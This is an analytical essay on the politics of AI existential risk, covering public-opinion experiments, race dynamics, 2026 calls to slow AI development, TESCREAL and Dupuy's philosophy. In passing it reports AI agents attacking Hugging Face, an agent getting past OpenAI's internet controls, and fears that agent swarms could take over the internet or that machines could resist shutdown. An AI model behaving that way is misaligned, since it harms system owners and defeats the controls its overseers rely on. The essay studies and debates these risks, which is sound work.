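*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

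Headlines about existential danger raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people thought AI was more likely to cause than that.

One result came close to supporting the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential danger rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment had more participants and found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance.

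A critic could reply that the participants read a few headlines once and could give every danger a high score, while a minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose which danger to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

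Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look at legislation and find little sign of distraction. President Biden's executive order of 2023 covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 the governor of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.)

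The available funding figures are incomplete but support the same conclusion. In August 2023, a few months after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. That is about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.

Britain is a better example for the critics. At the government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore did drop a present harm, but it turned more towards crime and national security than towards extinction.

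Corporate lobbying fits the distraction claim poorly. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and in 2024 it opposed California's bill on catastrophic risks. A company that wanted legislators to focus on catastrophe should have welcomed that bill.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. If depositors expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A critic who thinks the forecast of superintelligence works this way can't also call it false, because a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true. She could consistently say that the forecast produces a dangerous race and some accidents, but no superintelligence.

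The belief might encourage a race by attracting investment. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats the charge that talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains the investment better, and that the investment then increased worry about existential risk.

It might also change what governments think they would gain by winning. Suppose that two countries can each pause or race, and that each gets 50 if both pause. A country that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of a prize worth W and a 20 per cent chance of losing control, which costs it 200. It can expect

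0.8 × W − 0.2 × 200

If its leaders value the prize at 100, racing is worth 40 to them, so they do better to keep the pause. If they value it at 150, racing is worth 80 and the pause breaks down, although nothing about the machine has changed. But if they also come to believe that losing control would do 400 worth of harm, racing is worth only 40 again.

Forecasts of superintelligence can therefore encourage a race by emphasizing the size of the prize, or discourage one by emphasizing the danger. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a more detailed model of this kind and applies it to Donald Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins". In that model, his remark sets the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement.

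People who warn about the danger of superintelligence can also encourage the race to build it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is far too incautious, makes this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic wants to show rivals that a company can succeed while behaving responsibly, but to do so it joins the race, which leads others to join.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

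In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination between companies in democracies, and finally between governments, including authoritarian ones.

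OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused more work after an agent got past its internet controls. At the White House on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Each of these events can be read as cynical or sincere.

| Event | Cynical reading | Sincere reading | What would tell them apart |
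|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Staff who may own shares advertise how powerful their product is. | They have seen the systems and are afraid. | Whether signatories resign or give up shares if their employers don't slow down |
| Amodei's essay | A leading company wants rules that newcomers can't afford. | No company can slow down alone for long. | Whether Anthropic backs a law that costs it more than its rivals, and keeps its own delays when a rival gains ground |
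| OpenAI's pauses | The company had to repair its security and reputation anyway. | It judged its models unsafe. | Whether it ever pauses before an incident, and lets outsiders decide when to resume |
| White House accord | A promise without penalties heads off a law. | It is a first step towards binding rules. | Whether the signatories ask Congress to make the terms compulsory |

Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this theory to Anthropic. It adds that METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, is partly funded by a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married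 to the company's president.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, allows a partial test of the cartel theory. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would let regulators block a company's training runs as well as its releases. The law would apply only to the most advanced developers, leave them liable for damage and allow individual states to be stricter. These terms don't fit the theory well, though a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would have to meet them too.

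Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. This supports the sincere reading only weakly. He calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successor, but Anthropic's own rule is 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing a Reuters report. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month. The company's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, which fits the cynical reading, but one morning's trading in a volatile month is weak evidence.

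Amodei's opposition to a complete ban doesn't show whether he is sincere either. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He could be making that argument because he believes it or because he wants to protect his revenue.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) says that an industry shouldn't police itself even if its concern is genuine, so his argument doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that bank supervisors are effective only because the state can impose serious penalties, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. The company went public in November. Karpf's argument is about who should decide, and it becomes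 more urgent if the danger is real.

### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also trace the origins of these beliefs. They coined the acronym TESCREAL. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, expands it in *TESCREAL* as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle supplies much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence, and that its values descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* places both people who promote AI and people who fear it in the bundle, because they share intellectual origins.

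Some evidence supports Gebru and Torres's genealogy. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Amodei's 2013 debate with Yudkowsky also helps their case because it places Amodei in the subculture they describe, though it counts against the theory that he invented his fears to sell a product.

Such a history is most useful for judging values. If someone says that superintelligence would create a better kind of person, we can fairly ask where that idea of "better" comes from and whom it leaves out. But the history doesn't show whether a trained machine would resist shutdown. That prediction doesn't depend on a view about which human lives are worth more, and people with no connection to the seven movements can test it.

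Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for well-defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety procedures, instead of one system meant to do everything. Alombert gives similar advice. Developers who followed it would not build the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban, so people can oppose the same system even if they explain the origins of the fear in opposite ways.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

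Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher who taught at the École polytechnique in Paris and at Stanford, takes catastrophe as his starting point. He published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* in 2002. He observes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that people can know something with certainty and still not believe it. He retells a parable by Günther Anders, the philosopher Besnier borrowed from. Noah, tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that many people have died. When they ask when, he says "Tomorrow" and explains that they are the dead. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark so that the prediction "may become false".

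Ordinary prevention treats the future as a set of branching paths. A radio station forecasts traffic jams so that drivers will choose other roads, and its forecast describes only what would happen if they ignored it. Dupuy thinks that people find a catastrophe credible only if they regard it as part of a fixed future. He asks them to imagine looking back on it after it has happened.

If the flood is certain, however, building an ark cannot make the prediction false. Dupuy recognizes this paradox and replies that an event can seem accidental beforehand and inevitable afterwards, as when Oedipus kills his father at the crossroads. This describes how people experience tragedy, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. It is also unclear whether the method persuades anyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organizations, report that warnings of extinction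 have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Dupuy also quotes Hans Jonas as saying that it would be unjust to mock alarmists when the worst doesn't happen, since their warning may have prevented it. This is fair, but the same argument could excuse every failed prophecy. Amodei's fear about the internet will be easier to judge because it has a date. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, he could claim precautions worked, but he should then be able to show the attempts they stopped.

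The essay is about humanity's capacity to destroy itself and doesn't mention AI, but it shows that a French philosopher can distrust the technological pride of the age, as Stiegler's circle does, and still treat the end of humanity as a serious possibility. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, Dupuy (2022) also suggests that we should perhaps fear a long downward spiral more than one great catastrophe, because people can adapt to almost any misery.

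### Who gains from dismissing superintelligence?

People who dismiss superintelligence have interests too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. Nick Clegg warned against speculative predictions about AI while he was Meta's president of global affairs. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, one of the field's most prominent sceptics, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A government that wants to win an AI race also has a reason to call the danger a hoax.

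Most academic critics have no money at stake, but their training can still shape their views. A philosopher trained to interpret texts knows much more about analysing myths than about evaluating a training run. Treating superintelligence as a myth lets her stay within her expertise, and her colleagues already study the present harms she prefers to discuss. Wording can also assume an answer in advance. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks", although the disagreement is about whether the existential risks are actual.

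These motives don't show that the sceptics are wrong, just as Anthropic's flotation doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should discount LeCun's reassurances for the same reason. She would still have the transcripts from Hugging Face and the British test runs, which she could ask independent investigators to check.
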